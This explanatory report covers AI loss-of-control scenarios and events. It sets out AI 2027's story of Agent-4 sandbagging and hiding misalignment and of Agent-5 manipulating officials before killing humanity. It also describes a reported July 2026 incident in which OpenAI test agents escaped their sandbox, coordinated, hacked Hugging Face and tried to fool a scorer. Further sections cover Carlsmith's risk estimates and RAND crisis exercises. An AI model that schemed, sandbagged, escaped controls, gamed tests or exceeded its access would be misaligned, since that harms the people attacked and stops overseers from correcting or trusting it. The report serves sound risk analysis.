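In September 2027, Agent-3, which tests Agent-4 for OpenBrain, finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its performance on some safety-research tasks. Noise should make a model worse, so Agent-4 may have been underperforming on purpose. Probes of its internal activity also keep detecting thoughts about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work, but these probes are known to raise false alarms. OpenBrain's safety researchers have built deliberately misaligned models and found that their methods would not reliably detect or fix the misalignment. So Agent-4 may be hiding something, but the researchers can't prove it.

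Such evidence can fall well short of proof and still be a very good reason to stop, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the overseers initially see a 20 percent chance that Agent-4 is working against them, and that the noise result and the probe warnings are each four times as likely if it is. If the two signs are independent, the chance rises to 80 percent. If they have a common cause, so that the second adds nothing to the first, it rises only to 50 percent.

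Stopping is also risky, because DeepCent is only two months behind and a pause at OpenBrain could give the lead to a Chinese system that is no safer. After a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo, a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to pause. It votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to pause in the other.

### If the committee continues

OpenBrain retrains Agent-4 lightly, which removes the warning signs but not the fault. Agent-4 then builds Agent-5 to have a single goal, making the world safe for Agent-4. By November, 400,000 copies of Agent-5 work inside the company. Agent-5 wins over the committee, and then much of the government, mostly by giving excellent advice. It might already be able to seize power by force, but people could probably still shut it down, so it continues to lobby. AI 2027 describes December 2027 as probably the last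 month in which people had a plausible chance of controlling their future.

Hardly anyone notices. The economy booms in 2028, and people who lose their jobs receive generous support. Agent-5 tells the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and DeepCent's AI tells Beijing the same about America. Both countries give their AIs control of more factories and arms. In 2029 the two AIs arrange a peace treaty under which a jointly designed successor replaces them both. By mid-2030, people are in the way of the successor's factories. It releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities and then triggers them, killing most people within hours. Drones kill the survivors.

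This ending has no period of disorder and no recovery. An AI that people trust has no reason to interrupt their payments or their power supply. Life mostly improves during the about two and a half years between the last good chance to stop the AI and the killing, so a government that waited for serious damage before ordering a shutdown would act too late.

### If the committee stops

In AI 2027's other ending, OpenBrain locks the shared memory through which half a million copies of Agent-4 communicate. The copies then have to message each other in English, which people and weaker models can read. Researchers take frozen copies from earlier weeks, isolate them and ask each one the same questions about its past work. The copies can't coordinate their answers, so they contradict each other. With this evidence, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and restarts Agent-3.

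The next model, Safer-1, is still misaligned, but it reasons in plain English, so people can read its plans. It speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. By December, OpenBrain has lost its lead over DeepCent. The President has used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the US government powers over private industry, to shut down the AI projects of five American rivals and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world total rises from 20 to 50 percent, and by February 2028 it is ahead again.

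Regaining control therefore delays progress by a few months, five companies lose their AI projects, and power becomes dangerously concentrated. Some of the people now in charge fantasise about using the AI to take over the world. But the shutdown doesn't require cutting the power to a city, and nobody dies because of it.

Switching off Agent-4 disrupts little beyond OpenBrain's research, because Agent-4 runs only on computers the company controls and the public uses a weaker model, Agent-3-mini. OpenBrain can also go back to an older model, and America has enough computing power to make up for the lost speed. These advantages disappear quickly. A few months later, in the first ending, senior officials rely on Agent-5 every day. A theft could end OpenBrain's sole control even sooner. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal a copy of Agent-2 in under two hours. If they had stolen Agent-4, shutting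 it down in America would have left a working copy in China.

The shutdown also goes suspiciously well. Agent-4 has been running OpenBrain's network security and has good reason to expect trouble, yet it does not get a copy of itself out. AI 2027 acknowledges that this ending makes optimistic technical assumptions and does not recommend it as a plan. The ending's second gamble is relying on a safety case for the superhuman Safer-4 that, by April 2028, has been written mostly by AIs. If they have made a mistake, people will find out too late.

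The authors have since moved away from both the tidy shutdown and the single leading company. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind, and Agent-4 meets a different fate. The authors want something closer to the proposal in Axios' *First look* (2026), a verified slowdown by the United States and China that would spread the development of superhuman AI over perhaps a decade.

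### The story against events

The authors have graded their own predictions twice. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put measured progress at roughly 65 percent of the story's pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the predicted score for mid-2025 was 85 percent, but the best model reached 74.5 percent.

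In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 percent. At 75 percent, the "automated coder" would arrive in mid-2027. The automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. Earlier in the year, Kokotajlo had moved his own median for its arrival from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

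Some of the wrong predictions matter for the second ending. The story put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its competitors, but the AI Futures Project found the top American companies no more than two months apart, so a company that pauses alone could lose its lead within weeks. The story also assumed that by mid-2026 OpenBrain could keep out major criminal hacking groups. The AI Futures Project doubts that OpenAI or Anthropic had reached that level, although their model weights may be better protected. But China has apparently not merged its AI companies into one national project, and its models were about seven months behind. That gap would leave America much more time for a pause than the two months in the story.

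These grades cover the easier part of the forecast. Through 2026, the story mostly extends existing trends, and the authors always considered that part better grounded than the rest. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can grade the claims about alignment this way until something goes wrong.

The best-known criticism of AI 2027 concerns the model behind its dates. The model extrapolates the "time horizon", the length of coding task that AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In one version, each doubling of the horizon takes 10 percent less time than the last. A physicist who writes as titotal criticized this in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025). If the first doubling takes *T* months, infinitely many doublings take *T*/(1 − 0.9), or 10*T*, months in total. With a first doubling of 4.5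 months, the horizon becomes infinite within 45 months, whether AI starts with tasks that take an hour or a second. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the choice of curve, and titotal thought AI 2027 gave little reason for choosing this one.

The criticism was largely right. Changes in July 2025 moved the model's median back by a year and a half, and the authors later corrected a published graph that did not show the model's actual output. By August 2026, the AI Futures Project itself said the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses", and it now gives the most weight to estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers. That method and two others give similar dates. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the authors chose the inputs and admit they may have leaned towards their existing views.

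FutureSearch (2025), which co-wrote the forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did. The sceptical post *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicts that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself at the end of 2027. A later date would not invalidate the story's logic, but it would give people more time to improve their tests before they face the committee's choice.

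### Is there a second attempt?

In both endings, the decisive choice comes before any visible disaster. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that recovery after a disaster is impossible against a superhuman AI. Engineers usually make a technology safe by letting it fail, finding the cause and trying again. With AI, they can test only systems too weak to defeat humanity. The first system strong enough to do so has an option no earlier system had, so it may behave in ways no earlier test could reveal. If it does, nobody survives to correct the design.

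Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space probe, which engineers can't reach to repair after launch. They also compare it to chess, where a weak player can't predict which moves a top program will make but can predict that the program will win. By this analogy, people trying to contain a superior AI would be the weak player. In the book's own story, an AI releases a virus that causes cancer, and people respond by giving it more computing power because they need its help to find treatments.

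But chess players start with equal pieces. A grandmaster who gives up enough pieces can lose to a beginner, and a rogue AI might start with a few stolen chips against people who own the power stations. Superior intelligence guarantees victory only if it outweighs that handicap. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that a clever AI would wait until its intelligence outweighed the handicap, as Agent-5 does, so their case depends on the AI being patient as well as clever.

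Joseph Carlsmith left more room for correction in his 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He considered AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power over people would help them. He broke the risk before 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability that assumes all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|
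| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
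| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from about 5 percent to more than 10. His original figures are still useful because they separate a costly failure from a permanent one. They give a 13.5 percent chance of a trillion-dollar failure and a 5.4 percent chance of one that also becomes permanent. That leaves about 8 percent for a disaster after which people keep or regain control. Many of those disasters could be far milder than a depression, since a trillion dollars is about 1 percent of a year's world output.

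If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody recovers, the 40 percent in the fifth row should be 100, and the total rises to about 13 percent with every other figure unchanged. Carlsmith's main reason for a lower number is that damaging failures would give people strong incentives to fix these systems or stop using them. Power-seeking AIs would also face opposition from people and from other AIs. But a bad fix could make things worse, as when OpenBrain's retraining hides the fault in Agent-4.

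Much of this disagreement is about how long AI would be able to do great damage before it could take over. Suppose AI software has to double three times to get from the first ability to the second. People would have a year and a half to learn from failures if each doubling takes six months, but only three months if each takes one. It also matters whether misaligned systems reveal themselves in that time. An AI that expects to take over through its successor can wait, but one that expects its developers to retrain it next week may act despite poor odds because it won't get better ones. If it failed, people would be warned.

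People could also lose control without such a contest. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, leaders have less reason to listen, and strikes and boycotts lose their force. These losses reinforce each other. A company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits on political influence, and a government that depends on taxes from AI has less reason to restrain the company. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of control could be irreversible even if no AI plans a takeover or suddenly becomes much more capable.

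Oil states are a partial comparison. Governments that live on oil money often neglect their citizens, which supports the mechanism, but Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. So good institutions might prevent people from gradually losing control to AI if they are in place early. Regaining control later would be harder, because each year more of the supply of food, money and medical care would depend on AI, and switching it off would do more harm. Eventually, even though no AI had ever attacked them, people might be able to regain control only by accepting an economic depression.

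## July 2026: OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of AI agents, which are AI models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a command line. The agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not know for a week. They were trying to pass a test, whereas the dangerous model in *AI 2027* plots for months to put its own successor in charge.

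Most of the evidence comes from two reports published on 26 August. OpenAI's report covers the technical events and the clean-up. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found during six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning.

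### Two months of warnings

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can break into software. Each task names a flaw that the agent has to use to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI ran the test with its usual safeguards off to see everything the models could do. The agents had no direct internet access, but they shared a server that supplied software packages.

In May, agents in training runs began leaving each other notes on this server, starting with a request for a missing file. By 26 May, agents had used the server to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this activity at about the same time. A month later, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the server. An alert went off the next day, but the on-call staff traced it to the test and advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

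On 4 July, the agents used the server so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI found the intrusion, rebuilt the server, blocked the route the agents had used and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the agents were working together. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. Less than two days after the rebuilt server came online, agents were on the internet again.

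### From a test to an attack

In the July tests, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 95 percent of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also available to the public with safeguards.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help where other agents could see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents and over 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July.

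Impossible tasks were a major reason the agents came together. OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that no model has ever solved. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents also joined more often when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

The agents soon divided up the work. One with a large budget handed out assignments to hundreds of others. The agents set up mailboxes, asked each other to hold off on using shared equipment and, after one accidentally impersonated another, began to sign messages cryptographically. Their coordination did not always work well. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object.

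Within hours the agents had also worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, which would have been enough to pass. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would examine their transcripts, the records of their actions, and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up any such check, but the agents spent days trying to fool it, and they turned to Hugging Face partly because they hoped to find out how it worked.

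On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face login credentials that people had left exposed online. Early on 11 July, agents used these credentials and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to obtain confidential data, and that afternoon they ran their own commands on its servers. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They eventually ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part, including over 90 percent of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack.

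The attack had already weakened by the time Hugging Face ended it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended their runs, but don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. This may have been much easier than it would have been a day earlier, for reasons unrelated to anyone's defences.

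### What the agents wanted

The two reports differ slightly on motive. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions to copy. Wijk and colleagues think most of them wanted to understand the scorer, since many already believed their tasks had no solution. They examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The scorer was the main motive for around 60 percent, and solutions or records for around 30 percent. An AI did this sorting and the investigators did not check it closely, so the exact split is unreliable. In both accounts, the agents wanted to cheat on a test, not to harm Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

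Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Agents occasionally acted on ethical doubts. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, calling it social engineering. But no agent tried to alert a human, and the investigators found at most six that considered it.

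These findings rely mostly on analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that carried out the attack, because the roughly 1,300 transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read. The investigators didn't notice the model lying, but they aren't confident they would have. About 7 percent of the transcripts also contained results that the agents had faked while testing ways to deceive the scorer. The fakes the investigators found were small and obvious. The main sequence of events is more reliable because OpenAI and Hugging Face reconstructed it from their own systems.

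### Who noticed, and how long it took

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous AI system had broken in and that the company had used AI of its own to detect and analyse the intrusion. Hugging Face did not know whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It had reported the attack to law enforcement.

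OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. Then, on 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model broke further into OpenAI's systems and set off an alert. OpenAI began to stop the tests that afternoon. It found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of them after the attack, which meant the two companies had been investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

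How long control was absent depends on what one counts.

| Period | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents inside Hugging Face's live systems | 11 July | 13 July | About 2 days |
| From renewed internet access until OpenAI began stopping the tests | 8 July | 19 July | Almost 12 days |
| From first internet access through the server until OpenAI began stopping the tests | 26 May | 19 July | 54 days, with a break in early July |
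| From OpenAI's alert until it began stopping the tests | 19 July | 19 July | About 5.5 hours |
| From then until OpenAI shut down the last known version of the research model's family | 19 July | 29 July | 10 days |

The 12 days are the best measure of lost control in July. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any moment, but it didn't know it needed to. In Chin and colleagues' control loop, this was a failure of sensing. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of the models' written reasoning, and claims the new system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. Such a monitor would be much less useful against a model like Agent-4 in *AI 2027*.

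Regaining control was mostly ordinary, laborious work. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. The staff also blocked ExploitGym, cut network connections and started rebuilding the affected machines. Hugging Face had already revoked credentials and asked Modal, a cloud company, to shut the agents out of a customer's environment that they were using as a base.

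By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work using the research model's family, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. Four days later, it found and shut down another version from the same family, which had been running with little traffic. OpenAI controlled the computers involved and had records of what was running on them. Finding every copy of a model on computers belonging to thousands of strangers would be far harder.

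### What the incident cost

The direct damage was small. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the agents stole credentials and code, but that the only customer content they reached was five datasets apparently connected with cyber tests. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or the availability of its products. Neither company has given a total cost for the investigation and repairs, though Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of computing credits for their part alone.

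Most of the documented disruption came from OpenAI's response. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. These delays followed the break-in, but OpenAI was also worried about its next model's hacking abilities, so the break-in was not their only cause.

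OpenAI began a second round of stoppages after another agent escaped on 20 September. The agent, which was in a training run, got past a network filter and asked an outside chatbot a question. OpenAI ended the run and, according to the Press Trust of India, then paused all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

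OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. It does not appear to have announced a restart by 7 October 2026, so the cost of the pause is not yet known.

The growth model can be used to estimate roughly how far a short pause sets a laboratory back. If software efficiency doubles every six months and all progress stops for two weeks, the laboratory needs about a 5 percent improvement to catch up. If efficiency doubles every month, it needs a 38 percent improvement. OpenAI's setback in August was probably smaller than the first figure, because other research continued. But a pause would put a company furthest behind its rivals during a runaway, which is also when people would most need one.

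### How it differed from a runaway

The agents became more capable as a group by sharing tools and discoveries, but neither report describes them changing their own weights or building a successor. Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have. Sharing can improve a group quickly, but the possible gains are smaller than from self-redesign because every agent still runs on the same model.

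One generation of models had a weak connection to the next. The research model's training overlapped with the period when the message board and the internet access existed. In training, OpenAI had unintentionally rewarded agents that got around the limits of their environment, and this behaviour became more common in at least one run. Some of July's agents had therefore already practised parts of the misconduct. But people ran this process, not the AI, and they did not intend the result.

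The reports do not mention stolen weights either, so every known copy of the models stayed with OpenAI. But on 19 July, agents running on the other unreleased model found key material and code from the earlier intrusion and used them to regain administrator access. Another group rediscovered the message board after 13 July and began using its system of signatures. OpenAI therefore had to remove not only the first agents but also what they had left behind that later agents could use.

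The agents showed little sign of resisting removal. They often tried to get past automated security checks, but mostly when a check blocked their next step, and they rarely thought about hiding from people. When Hugging Face cut them off, some posted the news on the board and waited. Many took part in experiments that could end their own runs so that others could learn from the result, and one coordinator asked for a volunteer willing to accept "permadeath".

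The agents' sacrifices offer limited reassurance, because an agent that expects to fail its test either way loses little by stopping, and the usual reason to resist a shutdown hardly applies. The sacrifices also show that the agents could value the group's success above their own. Agents with that attitude might well defend the group if they believed a shutdown would end the whole project. The July agents never faced this choice, because most of them had stopped before anyone at OpenAI understood what was happening.

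The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested how close models are to copying themselves. Its *RepliBench* (April 2025) has 20 groups of tasks, which cover obtaining money and computing power, taking model weights out of a laboratory, installing them elsewhere and keeping the copy running. With ten attempts at each task, the best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a success rate above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 groups, but on only nine when the institute used the hardest versions. It had trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives the success rate on its self-replication tests as 5 percent in 2023 and 60 percent in 2025.

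These tests used simplified settings and models much weaker than those of July 2026. The July agents managed some of the same steps against real defences. They found credentials, took over other people's computers and sent commands to them for many hours. They would still have needed to take a very large set of weights and find enough specialised chips to run it. The reports don't show that they tried, so the incident is poor evidence about whether they could have.

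### Lost control or ordinary security failure?

The incident meets some definitions of loss of control but not others. OpenAI could not reliably direct its agents for 12 days, which roughly matches the wording in the EU's Code of Practice. But regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly, so the incident does not meet the 2026 definition by Bengio and colleagues. On the scale proposed by Stix and colleagues, it looks like a Deviation, the mildest degree.

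People who see the incident as an early case of lost control point to what the agents chose to do. OpenAI describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote in a personal post for Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot, and possibly the last. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

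The other reading is that OpenAI gave very capable hacking software too many ways to escape. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* finds mostly old lessons: isolating anything that runs code, limiting what each credential can do and watching how automated accounts behave. Only the attacker's speed and autonomy were new. Schneier, a security expert, asks why nobody is bringing charges against OpenAI and how the case differs from the Morris worm, a student's experimental program that had no goals but still escaped its maker's control and spread across the early internet in 1988.

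OpenAI's later experiments partly support this reading. When OpenAI gave the models the instructions and software setup that its customers use, their tendency to attack infrastructure during the test could fall more than 100-fold. Better safeguards could therefore have prevented a great deal. However, a runaway would most likely begin with an unreleased model inside a laboratory, and in July the customer safeguards were missing there.

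Poor security explains how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them joined an attack that many recognised as outside their task, or why none of them told anyone. Focusing on security is still the better way to prevent a repeat with similar models, since isolation and monitoring would have stopped these agents. It is less useful for later models, because the agents found several previously unknown flaws in the software meant to contain them, and OpenAI expects future models to find more.

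## RAND's crisis exercise: officials face AI agents that nobody controls

OpenAI could stop its agents in July 2026 because it controlled the computers their models ran on. If agents were spreading through other people's machines, governments would have to respond, possibly before knowing where the agents came from. RAND, an American policy research organisation, has rehearsed this scenario with officials and analysts.

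*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise, which began in spring 2025. In each run, the players spent two hours as members of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor. The players needed no preparation, and RAND told them to assume that technology and world politics had hardly changed.

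### The players and the script

A different group played each time. The first two columns of numbers include both current and former members of the US government.

| Group | Principals (top officials) | Government staff | Senior analysts | Junior analysts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 13 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
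| All | 7 | 10 | 18 | 15 | 50 |

Analysts from RAND and other institutions held 33 of the 50 seats. Only the fourth group was made up entirely of current or former officials, and the third had just one such official. The officials included former deputy secretaries, civil servants and several members of the military.

The script has two turns. In the first, a huge cyberattack hits machines and plants run by networked software, including self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A fictional intelligence assessment reports similar attacks around the world, but nobody knows who is responsible. The players have to advise the president on how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

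The second turn takes place a week later. The players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack and that nobody controls them. The agents have spread through cyber-physical systems worldwide and are taking over factories. They are undermining economies and armed forces, their motives are unknown, and they do not communicate. The players then reconsider their earlier advice and decide what to recommend.

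### Who did it?

In every run, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also keep China from acting elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help at once, because the two countries would need to lock down networks before the agents spread further.

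The United States could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time. So if US officials guessed wrong, they could start a second crisis and lose the partner they most needed to end the first.

How sure the players should be that China is responsible before confronting it depends on the harm each mistake would do. Let *A* be the harm from confronting China when a rogue AI is responsible, and *B* the harm from asking China for help when China is responsible. If *p* is the probability that China did it, confrontation has the lower expected harm only if *p* is greater than *A*/(*A* + *B*). If *A* is three times *B*, for example, *p* must be above 75 percent. Early evidence about a cyberattack may well not justify that much confidence.

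Waiting for better evidence is also risky, because the agents may be copying themselves. If their number doubles every day, there will be 128 times as many after a week, or about 11 times as many if it doubles every two days. Players therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. RAND calls these "no-regret" responses, which is a little optimistic, because isolating a data centre interrupts the services it runs and achieves nothing if the attacker never used it.

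In RAND's script, investigators take a week to identify the attacker, which may be optimistic. OpenAI needed about a week to trace the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents, even though it could search the agents' files. The intelligence in RAND's exercise is also certain. Real officials would probably get a judgement with a probability attached, and their agencies might disagree.

Players also wanted to know who owned the agents and whether the attack was deliberate. Identifying the model would not answer these questions, because an American model could be running on stolen servers in China, directed by a criminal gang or by nobody. To conclude that an AI has gone rogue, investigators have to rule out that someone is secretly directing it. A government behind a deliberate attack would also have good reason to claim that its AI had escaped.

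If American AI agents got into sensitive Chinese systems, it is also unclear how Washington would convince Beijing that this was not an attack, as the researcher Christopher LaRoche points out in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Players in all four runs of RAND's exercise wanted international cooperation that included China, and thought that a back channel set up in advance would help.

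The two governments have since taken a first step. US officials announced an incident line before the September 2026 summit (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*). The leaders agreed to set it up and planned to discuss it again in November. Its value will depend on what counts as an incident and who answers the call. The line would let officials exchange evidence quickly, but they would still have to decide whether to believe each other.

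### How disorder spreads beyond the attack

Players discussed war with China even though the event had caused only 26 deaths. They thought much of the danger lay in how governments and the public might react.

Players in every run wanted to know whether more attacks were coming. Not knowing made them favour more aggressive responses and preventive measures, even disruptive ones. That can be sensible, but it also lets a small attack cause a lot of disruption. If the authorities respond to one hijacked lorry by taking every self-driving lorry off the road, deliveries stop across the country.

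Players also worried that China or another state might take advantage while America was busy, and they asked for ways to deter this. But the attacks are worldwide, so Chinese officials would probably also be trying to identify the attacker, and American military preparations meant as deterrence could persuade them that Washington was responsible.

Two groups chose to discuss the public. In the first turn, they mainly wanted to prevent a panic that would interfere with the response. In the second, they considered what people might do to protect themselves. Some players thought the government might have to ask civilians to destroy dangerous machines, as a form of civil defence. Others objected that vigilantes could destroy equipment the country needed to end the crisis, and neither group reached agreement.

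The objection seems the stronger argument. Bystanders usually can't tell whether an AI controls a robot, and a crowd that smashes delivery robots may destroy a neighbourhood's food supply. Still, in some cases only the people nearby might be able to stop a dangerous machine in time. Officials would then have to tell them which machines to disable and how to do it without wrecking them.

People might not believe the advice. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on "societal warfare" covers seven other games about unrest, run between June 2025 and April 2026, in which China exploits anger about AI and lost jobs before physically attacking AI infrastructure. Players thought that hostile stories succeeded, even when they were unconvincing in themselves, because people already distrusted the government and AI companies. They also noticed that state and local officials might have to respond first,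 without clear communication from Washington. A well-written message on the day of the attack would do little to solve either problem.

Exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France produced a more hopeful result. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) found that giving specific, practical information to the people most at risk was more useful than broad warnings or silence. The attackers in that scenario were criminals using an AI model, so officials could at least assume ordinary motives.

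*AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), an Axios story that Ya Libnan republished, reports that AI company executives are also privately planning for a public and political revolt after an AI disaster. They think the most likely cause is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months, although OpenAI said it did not treat the scenarios in its exercises as inevitable. These anonymous predictions are weak evidence about timing, but they do show that some people close to the technology take the scenario seriously enough to plan for the political reaction.

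The AI's silence makes all of this harder. Officials can sometimes bargain with an attacker who makes demands, or deter one who has something to lose. Players wanted an analysis of the AI's "psychology", some way to communicate with it, and rules of engagement for an opponent that exists mainly in computer networks. Outsiders could easily misjudge an AI's motives. Someone who saw only what the July agents stole from Hugging Face would probably have suspected espionage. Records of the agents' reasoning corrected this impression, but a government might not have such records.

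One group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so officials could not rely on ordinary channels to warn the public, call foreign governments or give instructions to companies. For example, a shutdown order would be of little use if the power company couldn't tell whether it was genuine.

### Which systems should they switch off?

All four groups wanted to shut down systems that the attacker might have infected and to isolate critical infrastructure from further attack. But they quickly found that they did not know which systems were most at risk, whether the government could shut them down, or what would happen to the people who depended on them.

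Players had no list of existing systems to choose from, so they started from the critical infrastructure sectors that the Department of Homeland Security defines. Those sectors are much too broad for this purpose, because officials who know that "energy" is critical still don't know which control room to disconnect first.

Even with a complete list, the authorities would have to tell infected machines from healthy ones. Suppose a country has a million networked robots and the agents control 10,000 of them. A test detects 90 percent of the compromised robots and wrongly flags 5 percent of the healthy ones. The authorities would then switch off 9,000 compromised robots and 49,500 healthy ones, so about 85 percent of the robots they switched off would be healthy. This would be far less disruptive than switching off all million, but it would not eradicate the agents, because 1,000 compromised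 robots would still be running.

Stopping the agents also depends on where their models run. A large AI model needs specialised chips that a delivery robot does not carry. If the agents control robots from a few data centres, isolating those centres could stop the agents without anyone touching the robots. This would fail if the agents had left behind smaller programs that could work alone. The players wanted to analyse the agents quickly and to carry out a targeted shutdown. These aims are closely connected, because the analysis would tell the players which machines they could leave on.

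The government's ability to carry out a shutdown was equally uncertain. Private companies own and operate most of the systems, and some of the robots come from foreign manufacturers. The government would need their help within hours. An infected machine might also fail to respond to a remote command, so some players suggested building physical switches into products. Two groups discussed how this might work and raised concerns about security and civil rights. A switch that lets the government turn off millions of products is a tempting target for attackers, and a future government could misuse it. A switch that a person must press on the machine itself is safer but much slower to use.

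Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and legally cut the power to a rogue AI.

Players were least able to estimate how their emergency measures would affect society. They knew the measures would do serious social and economic damage, but they had no figures for it and asked for more analysis. Without figures, they could not compare the harm of a shutdown with the harm it might prevent.

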